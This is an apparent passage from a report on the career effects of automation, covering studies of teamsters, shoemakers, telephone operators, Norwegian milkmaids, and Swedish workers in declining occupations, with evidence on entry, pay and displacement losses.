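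In the example, a young person who takes the threatened job earns 210.6 over a career if lucky and 175.3 if unlucky. The unlucky outcome is about 12% less than the 200 they would have earned in the safe job. On this account, avoiding a doomed occupation protects young people, and the losses fall on those who entered just before it ended.

But that conclusion assumes that the safe job is always available and always pays 100. Its pay may fall if many young people crowd into safe work, and there may be no safe job to choose if the same technology also threatens most of the alternatives. The model describes one threatened occupation in an otherwise healthy economy. That was a fair description of the situation of teamsters in 1910, but it may be a poor description of what happens when a technology affects most office work at once.

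### Teamsters and motor trucks, 1900–1930

American businesses bought their first commercial motor truck in 1897, but for years nobody knew when trucks would become cheap and reliable enough to replace horses, or whether they would run on petrol or electricity. The First World War ended this uncertainty, because the army's trucks worked and the military sold many of them to civilians afterwards. In a later version of *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the years from about 1910 to 1919 as a period of "anticipatory dread", when teamsters could see trucks coming but had not yet lost much work to them. They counted male teamsters in the full census records.

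| Year | Teamsters | Share of employed men | Registered trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 1.75% | Hardly any |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 1.38% | About 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 1.07% | Just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 0.47% | About 3.5 million (1929) |

The number of teamsters fell by 17% in the 1910s and by 49% in the 1920s. The economists linked individual men from one census to the next to find out who was staying away. Men who were 20 in 1910 and 30 in 1920 were only about 66% as likely to have moved into the trade as men of the same age had been a decade earlier. Young men who were already teamsters were about 80% as likely to have stayed as their counterparts a decade earlier. The oldest men became more likely than before to enter the trade and to remain in it. In the 1920s, when trucks were widespread, entry and retention fell below their earlier levels at every age,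 with the largest declines still among younger men.

The older entrants are the most informative part of this evidence. Any declining occupation ages if it stops hiring, because the remaining workers grow older. The entry of men in their sixties into heavy outdoor work in a trade with no future is much harder to explain, unless the pay had become attractive to people who did not need the work to last. General labourers, who often moved into and out of driving teams, showed no comparable shift towards older men, so the pattern does not simply reflect older Americans changing jobs less that decade.

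The wage evidence is weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded union pay scales each year, and five cities have complete figures for teamsters from 1913 to 1931. Teamsters' pay relative to that of carpenters, painters and others who had earned similar amounts around 1900 was 8.1% higher in 1919 than in 1913–16. It then fell by 19.8% between 1919 and 1920. The model predicts a rise before the machine arrives and a fall afterward, but the rise is only marginally statistically significant. It also began in 1917, seven years into the supposed period of dread and in the year the United States entered the war. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that rail tonnage hardly changed during those years, apart from a dip in 1919, so a wartime freight boom probably was not responsible. However, rail tonnage is an imperfect check on demand for wagons, which carried goods within cities.

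The share of men who drove teams was already falling between 1900 and 1910, and the trade was already ageing somewhat, when the country had almost no trucks. Other things besides trucks were probably drawing young men away, and may have continued to do so in the following decade.

Young men who did leave horse-team work could find jobs driving motor vehicles. Between 1910 and 1920 the number of chauffeurs rose from 46,000 to 285,000, an increase larger than the combined losses among teamsters, stable hands and carriage drivers. Among men who left the teams for other work in the 1920s, 13% of those aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of those aged 56 to 65. A quarter of the older group became labourers, compared with 15% of the younger. A young teamster already knew the streets and how to load a wagon, and he had decades left to benefit from learning to drive, while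 an older man had less to gain from retraining.

Some of the same ageing occurred in women's trades. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a summary of the earlier version of the study, describes dressmakers and milliners, whose customers switched to ready-made clothes from department stores. The proportion of young women in these trades fell in the 1900s, and employment halved in the 1910s, then fell by another third by 1930. Among female telephone operators in the United States, the share aged 16 to 25 fell from 80% in 1910 to 30% in 1940 as automatic exchanges spread.

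### Occupations threatened by computers

The 2024 version adds a test from this century. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues matched these estimates to American survey data for 2005–19, kept the 301 largest occupations, and compared growth in those at high and low risk.

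An increase in risk from zero to 100% was associated with employment growth that was 3.5 percentage points a year slower, a difference of about 39% over the 14 years. Yet weekly earnings grew 0.37 points a year faster in the riskier occupations, or about 5% over the whole period, and the average age of their workers rose by almost an extra year. If computers had simply been replacing people, pay should have grown more slowly too. Its faster growth suggests that people were avoiding these occupations.

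Some of these occupations might already have been losing work to computers, so the economists repeated the analysis on 152 that had grown between 2005 and 2013 and had not shrunk by more than 18% afterwards. All three differences remained but were smaller. Older workers usually earn more, so average pay can rise in an ageing occupation without anyone getting a raise. When the economists adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, the extra earnings growth in these 152 occupations fell from 0.32 to 0.14 points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. For 2013–19 alone, it stayed at about 0.9 points. The evidence for a premium is fairly good for the years after the predictions appeared but doubtful for the period as a whole.

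Truck drivers, whose possible replacement by self-driving vehicles inspired the research, fit the theory only partly. Between 2005–06 and 2015–18, men aged 30 to 45 became much less likely to enter truck driving relative to comparable occupations, while many older men became more likely to. The youngest workers have the most to lose if an occupation disappears, but among men of 30 and under, entry into trucking changed about as much as entry into the comparison occupations.

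Cavounidis and colleagues also see signs that AI is already causing this kind of dread, although they do not measure it. If they are right, the number of young workers in an exposed occupation could start to fall before AI can do the work, simply because students who have read the forecasts avoid it. A fall in young employment would then be weak evidence that employers had automated the work. Pay data could partly distinguish the two causes, since wages should rise if young people avoid the occupation and fall if employers need fewer workers.

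### Avoiding an occupation and being shut out of it

Even a clear answer about pay would explain only why an occupation was losing young workers, not how those workers fared elsewhere. The young men missing from English bootmaking after 1860 might have earned more on the railways or less as farm labourers, and the census would show the same ageing workforce of bootmakers in either case.

People can also lose income when they choose their jobs freely. Suppose a young man would have earned 110 as a teamster if nobody had invented the truck, but sensibly takes a job at 100 because trucks are coming. The 10 he gives up counts towards his cohort's loss, even though no employer turned him away.

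To settle the matter, a researcher would need to trace people who never joined the trade but otherwise would have. Nobody can identify them exactly, so the best substitute is a group likely to have joined, such as bootmakers' sons or boys who grew up in bootmaking towns. The researcher would need to find them again at 30, 40 and 50, including those who had moved away, and learn their occupations and, if possible, their pay or property. They could then be compared with boys from similar families whose expected trade had not been mechanized. If the bootmakers' sons had caught up by 40, the trade's collapse would have given them a slow start at worst. A gap that persisted at 50 would be evidence of scarring.

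Similar records exist for American shoemakers. *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States* (Cockriel, 2024) studies the McKay stitcher, a machine first produced in 1861 that let a less skilled worker sew soles 60 times faster than a shoemaker could by hand. Its owner leased it selectively, and by 1870 there were about 700 machines in only 15 counties. Shoemakers near the machines, or near a cheap rail route from them, faced much stiffer competition than shoemakers in remote places. Cockriel linked men and their children across censuses and compared shoemakers with other craftsmen in more and less exposed counties.

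In the United States, existing shoemakers did suffer. Almost 70% of those in the most exposed counties had left the occupation by 1870, compared with about 54% in the least exposed, and those in the most exposed counties who reported property had about 15% less of it. Employment in the American industry fell by 29% in the 1860s, much faster than artisanal jobs disappeared in England on average. This supports Vipond's view that a slow pace protected English bootmakers. The comparison is rough, because more than half of American shoemakers changed occupation within ten years even where the machine posed little threat.

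Shoemakers' children also became less likely to enter the trade, with 29% becoming shoemakers in the decade before the stitcher and about half that share in the decade after it. Many of those living near the machines went to work in shoe factories, but often only for a time. By 1900, when a child who had been 10 at the start was 50, shoemakers' children from the most exposed counties were in occupations that paid up to 7.6% less, relative to the children of other craftsmen. They were more likely to be labourers and less likely to be managers, and they had not moved away in unusual numbers.

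The pay figures are typical wages for each occupation, so they don't capture differences in pay within an occupation. It is also hard to tell how much of the gap arose because the children could no longer enter the trade. Their fathers were losing money, and fewer of the children were full-time students in 1880, so part of the gap may come from growing up in a poorer household. Other families gained. Before the machine, people entering the shoe industry had fathers with more property than average. Afterwards, entrants' fathers had much less, because factory work was open to people who could never have learned the craft.

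The loss was slight for the generation as a whole. Shoemakers made up about 2% of American workers in 1860. If their children were a similar share of their cohort and each lost 7.6% of lifetime pay, the cohort would have lost about 0.15%, or roughly three weeks' pay per member over a 40-year career.

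## Linked records of telephone operators and dairy workers

Most research that links people across censuses has followed men, because women usually changed their surname when they married. Two studies have now traced women affected by automation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used family trees to find American telephone operators ten years on, and also examined young women who reached working age after most of the operators' jobs had gone. Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2023), in *Gender-Biased Technological Change*, used Norway's national registers to follow women from districts where machines replaced hand milking. The American operators ended up worse off, while the cohorts after them seem to have lost little, although the estimates are less precise than the headline result suggests. The Norwegian women eventually earned more than they otherwise would have.

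### From switchboards to dials

In 1920 most American telephone calls went through an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of working women did this job, as did 4% of young, white, American-born working women, whom the companies preferred. Their main employer was AT&T, which by the early 1920s employed more people than any other American company. Operators earned about as much as typists and more than they could in a factory. But up to 40% of them left each year, so many more women passed through the job than held it at any one time. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 were operators at some point.

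Switchboards became harder to run as the network grew, because every new subscriber had to be able to reach all the others. From 1917 AT&T's engineers advised its regional companies to install mechanical switches in large cities. Customers received telephones with a rotary dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved the switches to connect the call. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, but AT&T expected to need up to 80% fewer operators in large cities.

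The change from manual to dial, known as a cutover, took a few minutes after two or three years of preparation. Cutovers across the country were spread over decades. In AT&T's network, 32% of telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the last exchanges changed over in 1978. Economists can therefore compare cities that had lost their operators with similar cities that had not.

Feigenbaum and Gross dated each city's switch to dial service using a 1937 AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers told readers when to start dialling. They focus on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, where the whole city usually switched at once. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census. The timing depended mostly on a city's size and partly on regional managers' decisions. In Massachusetts, Lawrence switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill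 town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Young women's employment had been changing at about the same rate in cities about to switch as in those that were not.

As in bootmaking and driving horse teams, the workforce grew older as it shrank. Feigenbaum and Gross's national totals imply that the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators in the telephone industry fell from about 108,000 in 1930 to 42,000 in 1940, while the number aged over 25 rose from about 60,000 to 92,000. The remaining work was more complex, and the companies gave it to experienced women.

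### Finding the same women ten years later

Operators who married between censuses are usually hard to trace because their surnames changed. Descendants often know that two entries under different surnames refer to the same woman, so Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a public genealogy website where people build family trees and attach census entries, marriage records and birth certificates to their relatives. They started with about 157,000 operators from the 1920 and 1930 censuses, found over a third of them on the website, and could follow about half of those to the next census. This left 27,473 women, about 17% of the original group.

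People mostly add their own ancestors to these family trees, so women who never had children are probably underrepresented. Feigenbaum and Gross used characteristics such as age, marital status and birthplace to give more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace. This weighting can't correct for differences that arose after the first census, such as whether a woman later married or had children. Operators who stayed single and made a career of the job had the most to lose from dial telephones, and they may also have been the hardest to trace.

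For about three-quarters of the operators, the economists also traced working women from the same neighbourhood, an area of roughly 1,000 people. These women were the same race as the operator, were within five years of her age, and matched her in marital status, in whether they had children, and in whether they and their parents were born in America. Each operator had an average of 4.7 such matches.

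The neighbours show what was happening to other working women in the same city. In cities that kept their switchboards, women who had been operators at the first census were 24 percentage points more likely than their matched neighbours to be operators ten years later, compared with 16 points in cities that made the cutover. The 8-point difference is the estimated effect of the cutover, which reduced the operators' chance of still being in the job by about a third.

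### What happened to the operators

The table gives the same kind of estimate for three outcomes, by the woman's age at the first census. Figures are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column covers only women who were still working. A woman counts as having moved down if she fell to a lower tenth of occupations ranked by pay.

| Age at first census | Still an operator | Still working | Moved to a lower-paying occupation |
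|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 (−7.5 to −2.5) | −2.8 (−6.7 to +1.1) | +6.2 (−0.1 to +12.5) |
| 21–25 | −8.3 (−12.2 to −4.4) | −3.2 (−7.7 to +1.3) | +18.6 (+10.0 to +27.2) |
| 26 and over | −12.0 (−17.7 to −6.3) | −7.5 (−13.0 to −2.0) | +6.1 (−1.5 to +13.7) |

Women over 25 were the most likely to stay operators where the switchboards survived, so they had the most to lose. After a cutover, the share of them who were still operators fell by 12 percentage points, and they were about 7 points less likely to be working. This suggests that many of those who lost the job left paid work. Few operators of any age moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to the private switchboards of hotels, hospitals and large firms. Some older women moved to another city, and there is weak evidence that unmarried older women became more likely to marry.

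The estimated falls in employment for younger women are smaller and less precise, but they don't show that these women were unharmed or clearly did better than the older women. The gap between the oldest and youngest groups in the "still working" column is 4.7 points, which could have arisen by chance. In a looser version of the comparison, which doesn't pair each operator with her own matched neighbours, the fall for women aged 16 to 20 is 4.1 points and statistically significant.

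Younger women who kept working also ended up in occupations that paid, on average, about 6% less than those they would otherwise have been in. For women over 25 who kept working, the difference was about 3% and could be due to chance, so the younger women lost at least as much by this measure. They were already working as operators, but many were in their first jobs, and this is some of the best historical evidence that losing a first job to a machine can leave a person worse off years later.

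The time between the cutover and the measured losses is less clear, because the censuses are ten years apart and the cutover could have come at any point in between. A woman whose city switched in early 1929 had had about a year to recover by April 1930, while one whose city switched in 1921 had had about nine. The estimates therefore mix recent losses with old ones, and nobody has followed the same women for another decade to see whether they caught up.

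The estimates also average over everyone who was an operator at the first census, including women who resigned long before the cutover, so the loss to those dismissed must have been larger. In 1933 Ethel Best of the US Women's Bureau reported on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year after the job losses, the telephone company had re-employed 18, another 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants, and 27 had not found new jobs. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed, and then earned less than before.

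Many operators left each year, but the companies could not rely on turnover to avoid dismissals, because a manual exchange needed nearly its full staff until the day of the cutover. If 40% leave annually and nobody replaces them, only 22% remain after three years. Turnover did protect English bootmakers, because their jobs disappeared over decades.

### The cohorts who came after

Feigenbaum and Gross used a different design to study women who had never been operators. They compared young women in a city before its cutover with women of the same age there in later censuses, then compared that change with the change in cities that had not switched. Because each census covers different women, they did not need family trees to link records. The comparison measures the effect of losing the chance to become an operator, but it includes women who would never have wanted the job.

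After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50–80%. But the shares of young women who were working, married or in school did not measurably change.

Changes in young women's occupations suggest which jobs they took instead. Among those with jobs, the share who were telephone operators fell by 1.51 percentage points. The share working in restaurants rose by 0.81 points, and the share who were typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.52. The share working in beauty parlours or operating office machines rose by another 0.17 points.

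These shares add up to 100%, so some would have risen even if no would-be operator had found work, but then the share in secretarial work would have risen by only about 0.18 points and the share in restaurants by 0.06. The actual increases were much larger, which is good evidence that many women who might have been operators went into these two kinds of work.

Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up working in restaurants. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a summary of an earlier version of the research, reports that working women aged 19 to 22 had jobs that paid about as well as before, while those aged 16 to 18 more often had lower-paying ones.

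### How much harm the null result leaves room for

A finding of no measurable change can mean that nothing happened or that the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Here, the cutovers reduced the share of all young women who were operators by 0.66 percentage points. This is less than the 1.51 points given above because it counts women without jobs too. The estimated effect on the share in work is +0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.43. The 95% confidence interval is therefore

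$$0.03 \pm 1.96 \times 0.43$$

or about −0.81 to +0.87. A fall of 0.66 lies inside the interval, so the result is compatible with every lost operator's job having left one more young woman out of work. It is also compatible with a small rise in employment.

| Age | Change in share who were operators | Change in share working | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–25 | −0.66 | +0.03 | −0.81 to +0.87 |
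| 16–20 | −0.75 | −0.01 | −1.13 to +1.11 |
| 21–25 | −0.57 | +0.08 | −0.82 to +0.98 |

A loss that large is unlikely. If employment had fallen by 0.66 points, an estimate at least this far from the truth would occur about 11% of the time. Feigenbaum and Gross write that they can rule out a loss as large as the shock only at just above the 10% significance level. The evidence against a smaller loss is much weaker. If half the would-be operators had failed to find work, an estimate of +0.03 would not be surprising. The result is least informative about women aged 16 to 20, who lost the most operator jobs.

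The interval still limits how far employment could have fallen across the whole cohort. About 40% of young women were working, so even a fall of 0.81 points would have meant that only one working woman in fifty lost her job. The study is strong evidence against mass unemployment among the young women of these cities, but only moderate evidence that nearly everyone who would have become an operator found other work.

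### What the pay data can show

The census did not record wages until 1940, so nobody can compare young women's pay in a city before and after its cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross instead assigned each woman the 1940 median earnings of women in her occupation. By this measure, working women aged 16 to 20 were in occupations that paid 1.9% less after a cutover. The difference was close to zero for those aged 21 to 25.

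If the gap closed at 21, the loss would be 0.24% of earnings over a 40-year working life, or about five weeks' pay. Many women at the time stopped working when they married, and for someone who worked for only ten years the loss would be about 1%. But the gap may not have closed. Many of the women aged 21 to 25 had started work before their city switched, so their outcomes don't show how the youngest entrants fared later.

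The 1.9% estimate is probably too high. Only about 2% of working women aged 16 to 20 missed out on operators' jobs, so each would have had to lose almost all of her pay for them alone to lower the average by that much. The 95% interval is about 0.7% to 3.1%, and the true fall may well be near the low end.

Occupational medians also miss some losses. An experienced operator who started again as a junior typist counts as earning a typist's median pay, and a waitress whose employer cut her wages appears no worse off. For young operators who moved to other jobs, the medians overstate the drop in pay. By 1940 most operators were over 25 and many were senior, so the median for the occupation was probably higher than a beginner's pay had been.

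Feigenbaum and Gross made one check using actual wages, comparing cities that switched shortly before or after 1939, the year for which people reported their earnings. They found no clear fall in young women's pay, either overall or in the occupations that had absorbed the would-be operators. However, only 72 cities switched between 1938 and 1940, and they cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction. The cutovers removed about 2% of young women's jobs, so if the would-be operators had pushed down everyone else's pay by 3%, the harm to the others would have exceeded the direct loss, and this comparison would probably not have detected it.

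### New work, and where it failed to appear

Feigenbaum and Gross argue that young women kept finding jobs because employers created new work for them. They draw on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation makes some workers easier to hire and so gives businesses a reason to create tasks for them. These new tasks don't have to involve a new invention. For example, a doctor who had never employed a stenographer might hire one to take patients' notes once the telephone company had stopped recruiting young women.

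The economists looked for industries that began hiring workers in an occupation they had not previously employed in the same city. Most of the growth in secretarial work after a cutover was in industries new to such work, as the theory predicts. There was no similar pattern in restaurants, which had always employed waitresses and may simply have needed more.

Other explanations fit the evidence less well. Dial telephones can't have created many jobs by saving time or money, because they saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone a year, and telephone charges usually rose after a cutover. There was no matching growth in the numbers of electricians, car mechanics or truck drivers to suggest that electricity or motor vehicles were transforming the same cities at the same time. Young white women's share of the other occupations also did not rise, as it should have if they had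 pushed out other groups, such as Black women.

It is harder to rule out that businesses were already expanding in the cities where AT&T chose to switch. A growing city needs more telephone lines and more typists. The results did not change with controls for each city's mix of industries and expected job growth, which makes this explanation less likely.

Young women's employment fell after a cutover in the cities where the Great Depression began most severely, and it fell further where the slump was deeper. Job losses also seem to have exceeded gains in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, where most employers hired men. The average effect of about zero therefore includes places where entrants lost out, and an 18-year-old's chances depended on whether other employers near her were hiring women.

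In most cities, other jobs were available to young women who might have become telephone operators, because office work was expanding throughout the period and dial service had no effect on typing or secretarial work. Feigenbaum and Gross note that automated telephone switching affected a small share of jobs compared with software, robots or AI.

### Milking machines in Norway

On Norwegian farms, unmarried women aged about 16 to 25 did most of the hand milking. Norway lifted its import restrictions on farm machinery in 1951, and the number of milking machines rose from about 6,400 to 40,000 during the decade. A machine cost about half a year's wages for a male farm servant and was worthwhile on a farm with as few as four cows. Between 1948 and 1961, the number of women hired for farm work fell by 80%. Men took over the milking, using the machines, and men who lost other farm work could often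 find jobs nearby in construction, fishing or forestry.

Ager and colleagues had better records than any historian of the United States, because Norwegians keep the same personal identity number when they marry. Their 2023 paper covers about 380,000 women from rural districts who were aged 16 to 25 at some point between 1930 and 1970. The published version covers about 725,000 women and men, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological change and the transformation of women's work in the twentieth century* (2026).

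The economists could not simply compare farms with and without machines, since a farmer might buy one because the milkmaids had already left. Kō Reiki (2026) explains in a Japanese labour journal article, *技術革新は女性の労働をどう変えたか*, that in the published version they therefore predicted each district's uptake from two things that local women's decisions could hardly affect: the number of machines per farm in the whole country, and the number of cows per farm in the district around 1930. Before the machines arrived, women from districts with many cows per farm had been no more likely to leave than women from other districts.

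Norway's yearly income records begin only in 1967, so the evidence on women's early careers comes from a late group, women who turned 16 in 1970. In the 2023 paper, women from districts more exposed to milking machines earned 26–36% less in their first three years than those from less exposed districts. There was no significant gap after ten years, and after twenty the women from more exposed districts earned about 25% more.

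These percentages are easy to misread because the economists measured income as $\ln(1+\text{income})$, which lets them include people who earned nothing but gives those people great weight. If a woman who would have earned 10,000 kroner earns nothing, her figure falls by about 9.2. If this happens to three women in a hundred, the average falls by 0.28, which looks like a 24% cut in everybody's income. Ager and colleagues report that, after three years, the share of women with no income was about three points higher in the exposed districts. Most of the apparent early loss could therefore come from a small number of women with no earnings, some of whom were still at school. Much of the later gain could likewise come from more women having paid work.

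The published version ranks people by income instead, which avoids most of this problem. It shows the same reversal a little later. According to the American Economic Association, women's incomes were 4 to 13 percentile ranks lower during the first five years for each additional machine per farm. The gap began to reverse around year 15, and after 20 to 25 years women from districts with more machines ranked higher. Rural districts averaged only seven machines per 100 farms over the whole period, so the typical early loss was probably much smaller than that.

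For older cohorts, the registers show only women's outcomes later in life. The economists report that a one-standard-deviation increase in a district's exposure to the machines made women about 2 percentage points less likely to work in farming later in life, when only about 9% did so. Such an increase is roughly the difference between an average district and a fairly heavily exposed one. It also made women 0.8 points more likely to move to a city, from a baseline of 40%, and raised their income at about age 45 by one percentile rank. These are averages over all women born in the district, most of whom would never have become milkmaids, so the effect on those who would have was presumably larger.

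Women from exposed districts also stayed in education longer, and more of them took skilled or public-sector jobs. Kō reports that they had fewer children and had them later. Their children had more education and higher incomes than the children of less exposed women. Men's income ranks hardly changed.

Age mattered differently here than among American operators. The effects were concentrated among women aged 16 to 25, with almost none among those aged 36 to 45. Young women had done most of the hired milking, whereas many older women on farms were farmers' wives, who had other work to do there.

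Ager, Goñi and Salvanes (2026) explain the later gains by arguing that milking machines led young women to move. Many would already have earned more in a city, but leaving meant giving up family support and paying for an education that was rarely available nearby. Once milking jobs disappeared, they had less reason to stay. Philipp Ager told the University of Mannheim that the good outcomes would have been impossible without the initial investment in education.

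The timing also helped, because the women who turned 16 in 1970 started work as Norway was expanding its local welfare services, which hired many women as teachers, carers and clerks. Milking paid little, too. In the 1950s a milkmaid's yearly wage would have covered about a quarter of what a working-class city family with two children spent in a year, so leaving for office work or teaching could easily be an improvement. The American operators had less to gain from moving because they already had one of the better jobs open to young women. A graduate who can't get a first job in law or software today also has less to gain by going elsewhere.

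## Career records of workers already in computerised occupations

Censuses taken ten years apart can show where a displaced telephone operator ended up, but not what she earned in between. Sweden and the Netherlands have yearly earnings records for people who were working while computers and industrial robots spread. Some economists have used these records to follow everyone in an affected occupation or firm, including people who never lost a job, and find average earnings losses of a few per cent. Others follow only people who lost a job, and find that their earnings fall by about a quarter in the first year and are still lower a decade later.

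### Swedish workers whose occupations shrank

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, studied 877,324 Swedes who were employed and aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They added up what each person earned from 1986 to 2013, when the oldest turned 64, and compared people whose 1985 occupation later shrank with people whose occupation did not.

Edin and colleagues used American figures to decide which occupations had shrunk, because later Swedish records group occupations too broadly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook separates typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. They counted an occupation as declining if American employment in it fell by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016. In 1985, 13% of Swedish employees worked in such occupations, including typists, office telephone operators, machine fitters and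 seamstresses, and 8% of all employees worked in occupations whose decline was linked to technology. By 2013, Swedish employment in the declining occupations was a fifth to a third lower than if it had kept pace with other occupations, depending on the comparison.

The handbook's 1986–87 edition also contained a forecast for each occupation, on a five-step scale from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". The economists needed these forecasts because, as with the American teamsters, people with good alternatives may avoid an occupation they expect to shrink, and those who remain might have earned less anyway. If two occupations had the same forecast in 1986 but only one then collapsed, its workers probably did not expect the collapse, and a later gap in earnings is more likely to result from it. The forecasts were American, so the economists also adjusted for each occupation's earlier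 growth in Sweden.

The table gives their results for two comparisons. The broad one adjusts for sex, age, education, county and earnings in 1985. The narrow one also adjusts for the forecasts and compares people in similar occupations and industries.

| Difference for workers in declining occupations | Broad comparison | Narrow comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | −5.0% | −1.8% |
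| Years employed (average 23.4) | −0.49 | −0.19 |
| Days unemployed, 1992–2013 | +52 | +18 |
| Days in state retraining, 1992–2013 | +11 | +5 |
| Chance of being in the same occupation in 2013 (average 29%) | −11 points | −4.5 points |

In the broad comparison, people from declining occupations worked about 2% fewer years and earned 5% less, so roughly three percentage points of the loss came from lower earnings in the years they worked. In the narrow comparison, lower earnings while working and fewer years of work each account for about half of the loss. Edin and colleagues attribute about a third of the lost employment to registered unemployment and just under a tenth to state retraining. The rest may be unregistered job search, private retraining or time outside the labour force.

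The narrow comparison is fairer in one respect, because it removes small differences in background that remain in the broad one. Men in declining occupations had scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the army's cognitive tests, and the broad comparison removes most of that gap. But the narrow comparison also covers occupations whose fortunes differed less, so it should show a smaller loss. Its estimates for years employed and days unemployed are small enough to be due to chance.

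Losses built up slowly, and in the narrow comparison none appeared in the first five to ten years. In both comparisons, yearly losses were largest during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

Edin and colleagues argue that these gaps between groups overstate the loss, because new technology probably raised pay in the other occupations. If it raised pay there by 1%, a measured gap of 5% would mean a true loss of about 4%. Former typists crowding into similar jobs would instead lower pay there, and the gap would understate the loss. To check for this, the economists dropped groups of related occupations in which some had shrunk and others had not. The estimated loss rose only slightly, to between 3% and 6%, so crowding was probably modest.

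Sweden spends heavily on helping people change jobs, and its unions have generally welcomed new technology. This may have reduced the losses, although an earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in the United States, with less precise estimates.

### Why the lowest-paid typists lost most

People in the bottom third of their occupation's pay in 1985 lost 8–11% of their earnings and 1.2–1.4 years of employment over the 28 years. Those in the top third lost little or nothing. The pattern remained when the economists ranked people against others of the same age, sex and county, so young workers' generally lower pay does not explain it.

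The simplest economic model of job choice predicts that the best workers in an occupation lose more than the worst when they have to leave it. Edin and colleagues use the example of typists who could become cashiers. A poor typist can become a poor cashier and earn about as much as before, but few of the best typists would be equally outstanding cashiers, so most of them would earn less.

To explain why the weakest typists lost most, the economists add the time it takes to find a new job, which they assume is longer for people who would also be weak in the new occupation. An excellent typist who sees the trade declining can move before losing her job, while a weak one stays until her employer dismisses her and then struggles to find another job. The records fit this account. The highest and lowest earners were both more likely than those in the middle to leave a declining occupation, but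 the lowest earners spent much longer unemployed.

### What job loss costs, and what technology adds

In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (2026), Athey, Simon and colleagues used Swedish records to study people known to have lost their jobs. They followed about 180,000 workers from 21,000 workplaces that closed, or shed at least 90% of their staff, between 1997 and 2014. All had worked there for at least three years. The economists matched each worker with three similar people whose workplaces survived.

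A year after the closure, the displaced workers earned 24% less than the matched workers. Ten years after, they still earned 8% less. In the first year, 13% of them had no earnings, compared with 3% of the matched workers.

Workplaces close for many reasons, so these figures measure the cost of losing a job rather than the cost of new technology. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimated how much technological change adds to that cost. They used American job adverts to measure how quickly each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017, then compared this with survey data on the earnings of displaced workers. Earnings fell most for workers displaced from occupations where these requirements grew fastest.

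Braxton and Taska conclude that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. On average, if a displaced worker's pay drops by 20%, about nine percentage points of that drop are due to technology. The 45% refers to lost earnings, not to the share of job losses that technology caused. For example, a bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt for reasons unrelated to computers may find that other firms now want bookkeepers who know software she has never used, and take a worse-paid job that requires only her old skills. The Stone Centre's summary of the research, *Technological change and the consequences of job loss*, confirms that the result comes from people who changed occupation. Huckfeldt, in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, likewise found that the cost of job loss falls mainly on people who end up in less skilled occupations, which happens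 more often in recessions.

Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels reached a similar estimate using a different method in an April 2026 research note. They followed more than 20,000 Americans in two government surveys, one of people born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other of people born in the 1980s. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment in each decade since 1980, and treated people who lost jobs in them as displaced by technology. The CHRO Association's *When tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years* describes these occupations as shrinking and heavy in routine work, which follows rules closely enough for a machine or program to do it.

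Over the ten years after losing a job, the earnings of people displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of people displaced from other occupations. Ordinary job loss therefore accounts for about half the gap and technology for the other half, close to Braxton and Taska's 45%. The agreement is encouraging because the two pairs of economists measured technology in different ways. But many routine factory jobs also disappeared because of imports and offshoring, so any estimate of technology's effect based on shrinking occupations may include some of that damage.

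Mei and Rindels found that people displaced by technology took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn't just lead to unemployment* that their pay fell by over 3% on re-employment, while the fall for others was negligible. In a recession, technology-related job loss led to about three more weeks of unemployment. The wages of people who retrained within three years grew by about two percentage points more over the decade. Retraining may have helped them, but people who choose to retrain may also be more determined or have better prospects.

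### How the small and large estimates fit together

The Swedish estimate of 2–5% is an average over everyone who was in a declining occupation in 1985, whereas the 24% loss is an average over people who all lost their jobs. The Swedish group includes typists who became office managers as well as those who kept typing until they retired. Most people would have changed occupation anyway, since only 29% of the whole sample were in the same one 28 years later. An occupation can therefore shrink a great deal while employers dismiss few people, as happened in English bootmaking.

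Let $p$ be the share of workers who lose their jobs because the occupation declines, over and above those who would have lost them anyway. Let $L_d$ be the loss to each of these people and $L_r$ the loss to each of the rest. Then

$$\text{average loss} = p \times L_d + (1-p) \times L_r$$

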